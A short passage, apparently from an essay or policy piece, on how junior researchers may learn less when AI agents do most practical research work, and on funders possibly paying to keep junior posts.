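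Newcomers learn from talking with experienced colleagues and from finding their own mistakes. Someone who has never built an experiment may not notice when an agent has built one badly. Nobody appears to have measured how well people learn research when agents do most of the practical work. Employers have little reason to keep junior posts just to find out, since the people they train may leave, so funders would probably have to pay for some of those posts.
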